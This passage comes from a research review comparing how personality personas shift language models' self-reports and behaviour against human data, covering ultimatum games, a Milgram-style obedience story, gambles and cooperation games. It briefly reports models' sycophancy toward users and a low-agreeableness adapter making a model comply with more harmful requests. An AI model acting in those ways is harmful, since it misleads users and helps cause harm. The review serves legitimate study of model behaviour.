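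Across the three styles, beta ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, and at least one of the sycophancy results was significant. The self-regulated persona had no detectable effect on risk-taking in any style. On the questionnaire, it showed up more clearly in conscientiousness than in self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness.

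A model can therefore exaggerate a trait when it describes itself while its behaviour hardly changes. If a study reports only that its personas scored far outside the human range, it has shown amplification only in questionnaire answers.

However, the result does not establish that agents show agreeableness less than people do. Beta measures how well a score separates two groups of runs, so, like Cohen's d, it is larger when the answers barely vary. The default character is also already agreeable, so an agreeable persona can add little, and a disagreeable one would have been a stronger test.

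The effect expected from human data is also small. If the persona raised agreeableness by one human standard deviation, and agreeableness correlates with giving in to others at 0.20, sycophancy should rise by a fifth of a standard deviation. Beta would then be about 0.2, which is within the range that the three styles produced. The experiment is good evidence against strong amplification in this task, but it cannot distinguish a human-sized effect from none.

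### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Most of the same team returned to the question in 2026. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the Big Five were too broad, since broad traits also predict single actions weakly in people. They turned to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on whether they think the action is good (attitude), whether others expect it of them (subjective norm) and whether they feel able to do it (perceived control).

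The new study used the same four tasks and 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Each planned-behaviour questionnaire asked about one of two opposite policies, such as playing the card game cautiously or playing for large gains. The model was not told to act on its answers. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the type of questionnaire, whether the task followed in the same conversation or took place in a separate one, and whether the runs differed in sampling settings or in an assigned character. For each model, they correlated answers with behaviour over about 54 runs.

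These are the average correlations for the planned-behaviour questions when no character was assigned. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of conversation matched its behaviour in the other:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
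| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, correlations for the first three tasks averaged 0.40, close to the 0.47 found in people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three gave significant correlations, only one of them in the expected direction. About 27 should have been significant in the expected direction if the true correlation were 0.20, and about nine if it were 0.10, so the small number of runs is not enough to explain the result. The narrow range of personalities among runs without a persona may explain it.

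The sycophancy results show why the same-conversation figures need to be interpreted carefully. Models gave fairly similar answers about deferring to others whether or not the questions and the behavioural test shared a conversation, but their behaviour changed. Qwen3-235B's sycophancy in one setting correlated at −0.96 with its sycophancy in the other. Being asked about a policy evidently made models more likely to follow it, and the correlation between their answers and their behaviour disappeared once the questions were no longer in the conversation.

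A manipulation check can alter the behaviour it is meant to validate. If an agent answers questions about kindness immediately before it sells the bicycle, the questions may lead it to give a larger discount. If the human sellers filled in their questionnaire on another day, a researcher could mistake the effect of the questions for amplification.

For implicit bias, the correlation was negative. Models that stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias sorted them in a more stereotyped way, whether or not the questions were in the same conversation as the sorting task. Anyone who used the stated intention to measure the trait would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changes what models state about bias more than it changes the associations they have learned.

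They also tested whether assigning a character would help, using 30 descriptions that varied in occupation, background and personality. As a manipulation check, they compared the effect of the characters with that of changing the sampling settings. The characters made answers more varied in half of the combinations of model and task, and more consistent between conversations in three quarters of them. But they did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it. Across separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and the one for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09. The link weakened but persisted in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models whose answers had still predicted behaviour across conversations.

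The characters did change the self-reports, so the result can't be explained by the characters failing to take hold. But the characters did not differ by known amounts of any trait, so the study gives no slope to compare with people's. The main text links honesty to attitude and risk-taking to perceived control, but an appendix links them the other way round, so the 0.67 for honesty and attitude is less convincing as a prediction made in advance.

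### Questions and decisions that match more closely

Another possible reason for the gap is that questionnaires designed for people cover the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models without personas answered each question 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable scales, and Contreras compared the models' scores on them with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

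The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of them. The people's ratings did reflect some consistent differences between the models, because they correlated at 0.51 with those of three other language models acting as judges. Wordiness was the only trait with much of a correlation between self-description and people's ratings, at 0.40, and even that was uncertain with 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more cautious than average.

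On one scale, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. Judge models and the models they rate may have a similar idea of what a good assistant is. The evidence for this is a single test with a p-value of 0.04, but researchers often use one model to confirm that another has taken on a persona, so it is sensible to collect a sample of human ratings too.

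*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a human baseline. Yang and colleagues wrote short scenarios in which a person or model chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to share, and then explains the choice. They kept 11 scenarios in which the decisions of 47 or 94 Chinese participants correlated with the matching part of a Big Five questionnaire, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and Yang and colleagues converted the scores to positions in the human distribution.

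They then assigned 14 models personas at 2 or 4 on the five-point scale, which is much closer to ordinary people than most personas in this field. These are the average distances between the assigned level and the measured one for four of the models:

| | Questionnaire | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |

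Decisions were further from the target than questionnaire answers in 12 of the 14 models. In this table, the three newer models match the persona better than GPT-4o on the questionnaire but slightly worse in their decisions, so a good questionnaire score doesn't reliably predict how well decisions will match. The distances are unsigned, so an agent with a target of 4 is equally far off at 3.5, where it shows too little of the trait, and at 4.5, where it shows too much. The results therefore show that control over behaviour is imprecise, but not whether agents exaggerate the trait.

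Some mismatch between questionnaire answers and decisions is normal. The average squared gap between the two scores was 0.45 for people and, without personas, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap in most models by having them state their personality, identify which trait the situation involved, and then plan a consistent response. Simply reminding the models of their persona achieved much of the same improvement. Models evidently do not always apply a persona they can describe accurately, but an agent that acts in character only after a reminder looks more like it is following instructions than like it has the trait.

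### How stable the scores are

Any comparison with people also uses questionnaire scores to measure the size of the trait difference, so errors in the scores affect the slope ratio. The effect is small when a persona moves agreeableness by 3.5 points on a five-point scale, but considerable when personas are one human standard deviation apart, which may be only half a point.

Repeating the same questions gives similar scores. When Contreras put every question in a fresh conversation, the scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (November 2026) also reports relatively stable trait profiles, more stable than scores for symptoms of mental illness, but it did not compare them with behaviour. Changing the format of the questions has a larger effect. In Contreras's study, the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated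 to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) made the largest set of measurements of how question order and wording affect answers, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 the same questions in 250 random orders and 100 rewordings, with the temperature at zero to keep other variation low. Answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, and smaller models varied more. Rewording added significantly to the variation in the four models above 50 billion parameters. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made those four models more consistent and small models much less consistent. Reasoning before answering generally made answers vary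 more.

An error of 0.3 on one question matters less for a trait score that averages several questions. The Big Five Inventory has nine questions on agreeableness, and if their errors were independent, the average would be off by only about 0.1. But if the order pushes all nine answers the same way, the errors will not average out, so researchers need to vary the order as well as repeat the test.

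Older results differ by model. *CAPE* (2025) found that the order of questions hardly affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo but changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that when the topic of conversation changed, simulated characters kept their relative positions on personal values less well than people do. *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models gave steadier answers and that chat history could make answers less steady. None of these models is still widely used as a leading system, but the studies are a reason to test each new model instead of relying on a published figure.

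Newer studies test personas twice, with conversation in between. The personas in *Stable Personas* had different levels of attention-deficit (ADHD) symptoms. Their scores on a self-report questionnaire held steady between the 6th and 18th turns, but observers saw the symptoms fade from their writing. Judged by the self-reports alone, one version of the moderate persona would also have seemed to have no effect at the outset. Its average score was 15.1, compared with 14.7 for models without a persona, but observers rated the two at 13.4 and 2.2.

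Scores can also be both stable and exaggerated. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients whose real questionnaire scores had been published. The simulated scores were nearly identical from one conversation to the next but consistently too high, and in four of five models they rose further during a neutral conversation. The excess was greatest for the mildest cases, so the difference between mild and severe cases was smaller than among the real patients, which is the opposite of amplification. *PTCBENCH* found that scores can also change for reasons unrelated to time, such as a prompt that mentions losing a job.

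### A check to run before the main experiment

Researchers need a questionnaire to estimate how strongly the trait took hold and a short behavioural task to see whether it affects more than questionnaire answers. The questionnaire should have data from people and share as few words as possible with the persona prompt. A model trained to have the trait using one questionnaire should be tested with another, as *FATE-5* does. It also helps to present the answer options in both orders, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does, and to avoid telling the model that it is taking a psychological evaluation.

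The behavioural task should call for the same trait as the main experiment without resembling it. For the bicycle sellers, it could be replying to a customer who bought the wrong size last week. People who don't know which persona wrote each reply can rate a sample for kindness. If a judge model rates the rest, its ratings of that sample should agree with theirs.

Researchers should run both tests in a pilot study, before anyone has seen the main results, and repeat the questionnaire at the end of the main task. With agents, unlike people, a researcher can save the conversation, put the questions to a copy, and let the original continue without having seen them.

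The number of times to repeat the questionnaire depends on the precision required. If a trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 0.1. That is a fifth of the standard deviation among people, if theirs is 0.5. Thirty-six runs would halve the error. The runs should vary the order and wording of the questions, and each persona text needs its own set of runs.

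Some results should stop the study, or at least change what it can claim:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring levels of the trait overlap or come out in the wrong order | Rewrite the personas before collecting data |
| A persona of similar length that doesn't mention the trait changes the score as much | Stop, because the change is not specific to the trait |
| The questionnaire score changes but behaviour in the second task does not | Do not interpret a flat main result as weak expression of a trait, because the agent may never have had it |
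| Agents that answered the questionnaire first act differently in the main task | Move the questions to a copy of the conversation |
| By the end, the score has moved more than halfway to the next level | Shorten the task or analyse only its early rounds |

The mildly and strongly cautious personas in the foraging study, which behaved identically, would have been candidates for rewriting at this stage.

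These rules apply to a persona text or a whole study, never to single runs. Discarding the runs in which an "unkind" agent behaved kindly, on the grounds that the persona did not work, would make the agents' slope steeper and create false amplification. The human sample includes people who score as unkind and still treat a stranger well, and they are part of the reason the human slope is shallow.

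## Single decisions with human data: bargaining games, obedience and gambles

Amplification is easiest to measure in a task that people have already done. If the task is a single decision, the trait has no time to fade and no opponent's reply can change the result. Researchers have compared agents with people on such decisions using bargaining games, a version of Milgram's obedience experiment, and gambles. Only Ferraz and colleagues' data show how large a trait's effect is in agents relative to people. Most of the other studies show only whether the effect goes in the same direction in agents as in people.

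### Fair and selfish offers at five levels of D

Ferraz and colleagues used an ultimatum game over €40. The proposer either splits the money evenly or keeps €32 and offers €8. In a separate test, the responder is offered €8 and either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both players with nothing. The human data came from a German study of 2,079 proposers and 2,087 responders who had filled in a 70-item questionnaire on the D factor. They imagined the game and received no money, so their task was close to the agents'.

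The agents were 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. At each of five levels of D, every model played each role 2,000 times, half at a low temperature and half at a high one. Temperature made almost no difference. The share of agent proposers who offered the even split fell from 91.2 per cent at D1, the least selfish level, to 77.3 per cent at D2, 42.2 per cent at D3, 17.9 per cent at D4 and 16.8 per cent at D5. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted the people into five groups by questionnaire score, the share fell from 90.0 per cent in the lowest group to 34.4 per cent in the highest.

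D therefore changed the models' offers more than it changed people's, but how much more depends on the unit:

| Fall in fair offers | Models | People | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, lowest to highest level | 74.4 | 55.6 | 1.34 |
| Log odds, lowest to highest level | 3.94 | 2.84 | 1.39 |
| Log odds per standard deviation of D | 1.534 | 0.673 | 2.28 |

The ratio of 2.28 is larger mainly because a standard deviation covers a different distance on the scale in each group. Ferraz and colleagues assigned a fifth of the agents to each level, so the agents' standard deviation was 1.41 levels, and the end groups, D1 and D5, were 2.8 standard deviations apart. People's log odds fell by 2.84 between the end groups and by 0.673 per standard deviation, so their end groups must have been about 4.2 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation was therefore about 1.5 times as large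 for agents as for people, and treating the two as equal makes the agents' slope look steeper than it is.

None of the three ratios solves the problem of dose, because nobody knows where the five descriptions lie in the human distribution. Ferraz and colleagues measured how much neighbouring descriptions differed in meaning, rather than giving the agents a questionnaire, which they argue language models cannot meaningfully complete. They found roughly equal steps and take this as support for a real difference in sensitivity. However, equal steps in meaning between the descriptions do not show how far apart the people described would be.

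If models responded to D exactly as people do, a fall of 3.94 in log odds would require descriptions 5.9 standard deviations apart. A gap that wide is possible, because the D5 text describes someone who may enjoy other people's suffering. But in the human results, the highest group is about three standard deviations above average and the lowest about one below. Without amplification, the D5 text would have to describe someone nearly five standard deviations above average, so modest amplification is more likely than none.

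The human slope may be steeper than it would be with real money at stake. Research on people has found that unpleasant traits predict choices better in imagined games than in paid ones. In that case, the agents' slope would exceed the human slope by more if the people had played for cash.

Agents also made fewer fair offers overall than people did (49.1 per cent compared with 80.8 per cent). Most of this gap comes from the mix of personas, although Ferraz and colleagues interpret it as a more selfish baseline. Two fifths of the agents had one of the two most selfish descriptions, while most people score low on D. The totals in the November 2025 working paper also include agents without a persona. They imply that about 70 per cent of these agents offered the even split, even though their prompt told them to consider only acceptance and payoff.

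### Sudden switches in single models

Few models became selfish gradually. Twelve of the 17 chose the selfish split more than 99 per cent of the time at the high levels of D, and 14 made fair offers less than half the time at some level, most often from D3 onwards. Three models (DeepSeek 1.5B, Dolphin 3 and Llama 3.2) mostly stayed fair even at D5. The pooled data decline smoothly largely because the models switch at different levels of D. Averaging them produces a shallower curve than a typical model's own, so the pooled ratios probably understate amplification in many models.

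Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the most recent model in this group of studies, with 200 decisions per model in each role. Both models always offered the even split at D1 and D2 and never did so at D3, D4 or D5. A straight line through these results falls by 30 percentage points per level, compared with 21 for the open models and 16 for people, so the slope ratio relative to people is about 1.9. But a straight line describes this behaviour poorly, because the entire change happens between D2 and D3. No agent given the D3 text, which describes someone who balances self-interest with the interests of others, offered the even split, although most people did.

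The proposers' prompt may have made the decision unusually easy to infer from the trait. It defined the D factor as putting one's own benefit first, gave the agent a score from 1 to 5, and asked for a decision that reflected its personality. The version printed in the working paper also included an example answer in favor of the even split, which began "My low D-Factor makes me value fairness". People saw the same two options but no example answer.

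### Responders and the direction of spite

As responders, by contrast, the models accepted the €8 offer 68.9 per cent of the time at D1, 91.6 per cent at D3 and 75.4 per cent at D5. Over all levels, each standard deviation of D slightly raised the models' odds of acceptance, multiplying them by 1.20, whereas it greatly lowered the odds for people, multiplying them by 0.40.

Ferraz and colleagues give opposite accounts of the human trend. In the introduction they write that people high in D were more willing to accept an unfair offer, and they base a hypothesis on this, but in the results they report that such people rejected it more often. The original German study supports the results section. In that study, accepting counted as the prosocial choice, and prosocial choices became less common as D rose, in this game and all the others.

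People who score high on the D factor may refuse €8, even though taking it seems more selfish, because the factor includes a willingness to harm others for its own sake. A mainly spiteful person gives up the €8 that a mainly greedy person would take, so that the other player loses €32. Spite evidently mattered more than greed in the German study, but the money was imaginary, and an earlier meta-analysis that Ferraz and colleagues cite found weak or inconsistent links between single dark traits and responders' choices.

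An experiment with stronger prompts shows how easily a researcher's expectation can enter the result. For five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to spell out what each level of D meant for the decision. The low-D responder now felt compelled to punish greed even at a cost, and the high-D responder regarded €8 as better than nothing. These are the average correlations between D and the prosocial choice:

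| | Original prompts | Strong prompts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | −0.29 | +0.46 | −0.31 |
| Proposers | −0.57 | −0.70 | not given |

With the original prompts, these five models on average matched the human correlation for responders almost exactly, though they differed widely from one another. The strong prompts reversed the correlation because the new descriptions told selfish agents to accept, the opposite of what selfish people did, and the agents roughly followed them. Acceptance rates also moved further from the human rates in every model. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that making an agent more sensitive to a trait need not make it more like a person.

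The study also analysed the short justification that followed each decision. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 per cent of justifications at D1 and 9 per cent at D5, while "gain" rose from 30 to 73 per cent. This happened in both roles, even though responders' decisions changed little. Ferraz and colleagues describe a disconnect between what the models process and what they do. A simpler possibility is that forgiving responders at one end of the scale accept €8 to spare the other player and greedy ones at the other end accept it for the money, so their reasons should differ even when they make the same decision.

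### Why situational strength does not explain the difference

Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference between the roles to situational strength. In their view, a proposer must weigh fairness against profit with no clear answer, so personality matters, whereas a responder simply chooses between €8 and nothing. They cite Cooper and Withey, who doubted the evidence for this idea.

The human data contradict this explanation. If the responder's situation were too strong for traits to matter, D should have had less effect on human responders than on human proposers, but it had more. The log odds fell by 0.924 per standard deviation among responders and by 0.673 among proposers, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 76 percentage points for responders and 56 for proposers. About 81 per cent of people made the prosocial choice in each role, so responders were no more unanimous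 than proposers.

The models' overall acceptance rates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, whereas a strong situation should also make the models agree with one another. Differences between models accounted for 42 per cent of the variance in responders' decisions, compared with 4 per cent for the level of D. A more likely explanation is that the description of a selfish person points clearly to one choice for a proposer but to either choice for a responder, and that the models resolve this ambiguity differently. Running the game with separate descriptions of greed and spite would test this.

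### Kind agents that refuse to obey

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, also used the ultimatum game, but with two Big Five traits and a range of offers. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, played the responder, with $10 to be split. The prompts set trait levels with the nine-level adjective scale from Serapio-García and colleagues, and each combination of trait level and offer had 50 runs. The human comparison came from a 2007 dissertation by Pranjal Mehta, in which people higher in agreeableness or openness were more likely to accept unfair offers.

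More agreeable agents also accepted more offers, but more open agents accepted fewer in every model, which is the opposite of the human result. In every model except GPT-4, which was already obsolete when the test took place, raising a trait by one level sometimes moved acceptance the wrong way. Even without a persona, several models switched more suddenly than people do from rejecting to accepting as the offer rose.

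The same team then turned to Milgram's experiment with electric shocks. An agent wrote the part of "The Teacher" in a story, and the opening text listed the Teacher's personality traits. After each wrong answer by the learner, the agent wrote what the Teacher did next, and a model acting as judge decided whether the Teacher had stopped or hesitated. If the Teacher hesitated, the experimenter in the story ordered him to go on. These are the average levels at which the Teacher stopped, on a scale that runs higher than Milgram's 30 switches:

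| | Least agreeable | No persona | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

In all three models, a more agreeable Teacher stopped earlier. Zakazov and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Laurent Bègue and colleagues that ran a version of the experiment with people and found the reverse, with agreeable participants giving stronger shocks. Conscientious participants also gave stronger shocks. In the agents, conscientiousness made no significant difference compared with having no persona. Zakazov and colleagues did not test the most and least conscientious Teachers against each other, which would have been more sensitive. In Llama 3.3, the most conscientious Teacher went 6.3 levels further than the least conscientious, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors in the same direction as the human result.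 The gaps in GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were less than one level.

Two of the four combinations of trait and task had effects opposite to the human ones (openness in the ultimatum game and agreeableness in the obedience story), one had no clear effect, and one matched the human effect.

The reversal probably occurs because agreeable people are polite and cooperative, which favours obeying the experimenter, but also compassionate, which favours sparing the learner. Politeness and cooperation seem to have had the stronger effect in Bègue's participants, whereas compassion had the stronger effect in the models, whose most agreeable Teachers often apologised to the learner and expressed remorse. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treat agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the Teacher is. This fits the earlier finding that an adapter for low agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B comply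 with more harmful requests.

The story format may have contributed. A laboratory participant feels the experimenter's pressure, whereas a model writing a story only has to describe what a kind character would do, and kind characters in fiction usually refuse to torture people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to play the part, so Zakazov and colleagues excluded it. They could not run the experiment in the same form as Bègue, and neither study reports a slope on the other's scale. In any case, GPT-4o's drop of 24 levels is not amplification, because the human effect is in the opposite direction.

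The reversal held up with a reworded introduction to the story. GPT-4o then stopped at level 7.1 with the most agreeable persona and 35.3 with the least agreeable one. However, the size of the reversal depended on the version of the model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less willing to give shocks in general than the May 2024 version, and much more sensitive to the agreeable persona.

The most agreeable persona also changed the spread of results differently in each model. GPT-4o's Teachers with this persona all stopped at nearly the same point, with a standard deviation of 2.9 levels, compared with 8.2 without a persona. In DeepSeek V3, the same persona raised the standard deviation from 4.9 to 12.9, because some Teachers stopped early while others carried on.

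Agreeable personas have little room to change a model's questionnaire scores, but in the obedience story the agreeable persona moved GPT-4o by 24 levels and the disagreeable one by less than 5. A model's questionnaire answers can describe it as very kind even if, without a persona, it writes a Teacher who gives severe shocks.

### Openness and risky gambles

Researchers can describe behaviour more exactly with gambles. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) asked models how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a gamble, such as a 90 per cent chance of $100. That gamble pays $90 on average, so an agent that asks for exactly $90 is risk-neutral, and one that would settle for $80 is risk-averse.

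They summarised the answers to 56 gambles with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge gains and losses as follows:

value of a gain = (amount gained)^α

value of a loss = −λ × (amount lost)^β

When α is 1, twice the money is worth twice as much. When it is below 1, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so a smaller guaranteed sum becomes more attractive. An agent that judges probabilities correctly would accept about $89 instead of the gamble above if its α were 0.88, the typical human value, and $81 if its α were 0.5. For losses, a β below 1 has the opposite effect and makes people take risks to avoid a guaranteed loss. The factor λ is greater than 1 if losses hurt more than equal gains please.

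Without a persona, GPT-4o and the other larger models were close to 1 on each of these measures, so they behaved like calculators of average payoffs. Hartley and colleagues then set openness to four levels with the same kind of adjectives, with 15 runs at each. In people, openness goes with taking more risks for gains and fewer for losses, so it should correlate positively with both α and β. These are the rank correlations in each model, of which those closer to zero than about 0.25 could be due to chance:

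| | Gains (α) | Losses (β) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | −0.32 |

Two of the seven models matched the human direction on both measures, two showed no clear relation, and three showed the opposite direction on at least one measure. The two that matched were larger than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, from the same companies. Hartley and colleagues suggest that human-like biases get lost when developers make a smaller version of a model. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a large model, and it showed the opposite direction from humans for gains.

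In GPT-4o, α rose fairly reliably with openness (a rank correlation of 0.52), but a rank correlation does not measure how much it rose. GPT-4o never became risk-seeking for gains at any level of openness, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Hartley and colleagues compare these results with a meta-analysis in which openness accounted for 22 per cent of the differences in people's willingness to take risks. That figure describes a general tendency rather than choices among these gambles, so it cannot show how much α rises with openness in people.

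Only openness had a detectable effect on GPT-4o's α or β, and the effect was in the human direction. Research on people links the other four traits to risk-taking too. The openness effect might come from the word "unintelligent" in the low-openness prompt. An agent playing that part may miscalculate average payoffs, and its errors could look like an attitude to risk. The results for GPT-4 Turbo also suggest that the prompt's wording matters. Its behaviour changed in the human direction within the low levels and within the high levels, but not between them, where the prompt replaces one set of adjectives with its opposites.

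### Sharing and cooperation

The dictator game has no responder, so one player alone decides how much to give. Ferraz and colleagues predict that personas will have a strong effect in such games because the incentives do not determine the choice. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) describes a test with $100 to share with an anonymous coworker. It uses HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility, the tendency not to exploit others. The method blends a prompt for the high end of a trait with one for the low end in adjustable proportions, so the trait can be set to any strength in between.

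The traits that predict giving in people also predicted it in the agents, in the same order and with correlations of similar size. Emotionality had no effect in either group. This is the closest match with people among these studies, but similar correlations do not rule out that the agents showed the traits more strongly than people do, especially because the experimenters chose the range of the blend.

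Researchers have studied cooperation in people for longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten rounds of this game against five simple programs. Two of the programs always made the same choice, one chose at random, and two cooperated until the agent defected.

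Sakai and colleagues first measured each model's Big Five scores with a questionnaire, then put the scores in its prompt with one of them changed to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. When it was set to 5, both cooperated more, although GPT-5 was more careful with opponents that exploited it. The other four traits had little effect in these two models.

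More agreeable people also cooperate more, especially in the early rounds of a repeated game, so the effect in agents is in the same direction as in people. But never cooperating is a poor strategy even for a selfish agent. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points a round. Against a program that copies the agent's previous move, an agent that always defected earned 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while always cooperating would have earned 30. An unkind person who wanted to win would probably notice that constant defection scored worse.

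Sakai and colleagues had no people play the game, but published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect in people. On their questionnaire, people average 3.66 for agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.72. A score of 1 is therefore 3.7 standard deviations below average and a score of 5 is 1.9 above, a difference of 5.6. *Personality correlates of out group harm* (Columbus et al., 2024) reports a correlation of 0.18 between honesty-humility and cooperation in games of this kind, and describes honesty-humility as the strongest predictor among the broad traits. If agreeableness predicted cooperation equally well and half of people cooperated, cooperation would rise by 9 percentage points per standard deviation, or about 50 points between the two personas.

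Even a change from never to always cooperating would then give a slope only twice the human one. The ratio would be higher if agreeableness predicts cooperation less well than honesty-humility does, which is likely. Still, an extreme persona can account for much of a dramatic result. Total refusal to cooperate seems far outside human behaviour, but an agreeableness score of 1 is also far outside the normal human range.

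GPT-5's behaviour also changed when its prompt stated the personality scores it had given itself, including 4.27 for agreeableness. It cooperated nearly all the time with opponents that would cooperate in return, whereas without the scores it often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. An earlier study, *Assessing Behavioral Alignment of Personality-Driven Generative Agents in Social Dilemma Games* (Bose, Ogg and colleagues, 2024), used two games, including the ultimatum game, and found partial agreement with human studies. Zakazov and colleagues note that its results included no reversed effects, although its personas had only two levels per trait.

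### Choosing an investment

Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, gave GPT-4 a less familiar task. Each of 243 personas combined low, medium or high levels of all five traits and had $1,000 to invest in one of five companies. Before deciding, the persona could research each company up to five times, alone or by asking an expert. Three companies had the same average outcome but different risks. One had a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and otherwise gained 5 per cent, while another had a 50 per cent chance and otherwise gained 89 per cent. The other two had worse average outcomes but were environmentally friendly or technologically advanced.

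Borman and colleagues designed the task themselves so that GPT-4 couldn't have seen it in training. They took their predictions from earlier research on people and also asked the personas direct questions about the same behaviours:

| Trait effects in the human direction | Survey answers | Investment task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring to research alone | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Deciding quickly | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
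| Taking risks | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Interest in the green company | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the task, 16 of 18 effects matched the predictions, compared with 10 of 18 in the survey. This is unusual, because most studies find that personas show up more clearly in models' self-reports than in their behavior. The clearest mismatch was for neuroticism. Anxious people are expected to research longer before investing, but most highly neurotic personas used fewer than 5 of the 25 opportunities to do research.

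The match is less impressive than the count suggests. No people did the investment task, and the predictions came from research on quite different behaviours. For instance, the prediction that agreeable people decide quickly rests on a study of impulsive spending. Borman and colleagues also compared only the direction of each effect, so an effect ten times as large as the human one would count as a success. Their results show that GPT-4 can work out what a personality implies in an unfamiliar setting, but not how strongly it acts on those implications.

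The results below are grouped by the decision the agents made. Only the ultimatum game offers a direct measure of size, and there the answer depends on the role:

| Study and models | Decision and trait | Direction relative to people | Size relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and colleagues, 17 open models | Proposing a split, D factor | Same | 1.34 to 2.28 times, depending on the unit |
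| Ferraz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 | Proposing a split, D factor | Same | About 1.9 times, with a sudden switch |
| Ferraz and colleagues, 17 open models | Responding to a split, D factor | Slightly reversed overall | About a fifth as large |
| Zakazov and colleagues, 7 models | Responding to a split, agreeableness and openness | Same for agreeableness, opposite for openness | Unknown |
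| Zakazov and colleagues, 3 models | Obeying orders to give shocks, agreeableness and conscientiousness | Opposite for agreeableness, no clear effect for conscientiousness | No common scale |
| Hartley and colleagues, 7 models | Valuing gambles, openness | Same in 2 models, reversed on at least one measure in 3, unclear in 2 | Unknown |
| *Interpolative Decoding* | Sharing money, HEXACO traits | Same | Similar correlations, slopes unknown |
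| Sakai and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Cooperating, agreeableness | Same | Perhaps twice or more, by a rough estimate |
| Bose and colleagues | Two social dilemma games, Big Five | Partly the same | Unknown |
| Borman and colleagues, GPT-4 | Investing, Big Five | Same for 16 of 18 effects | Unknown |

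## Negotiations, teams and work with tools

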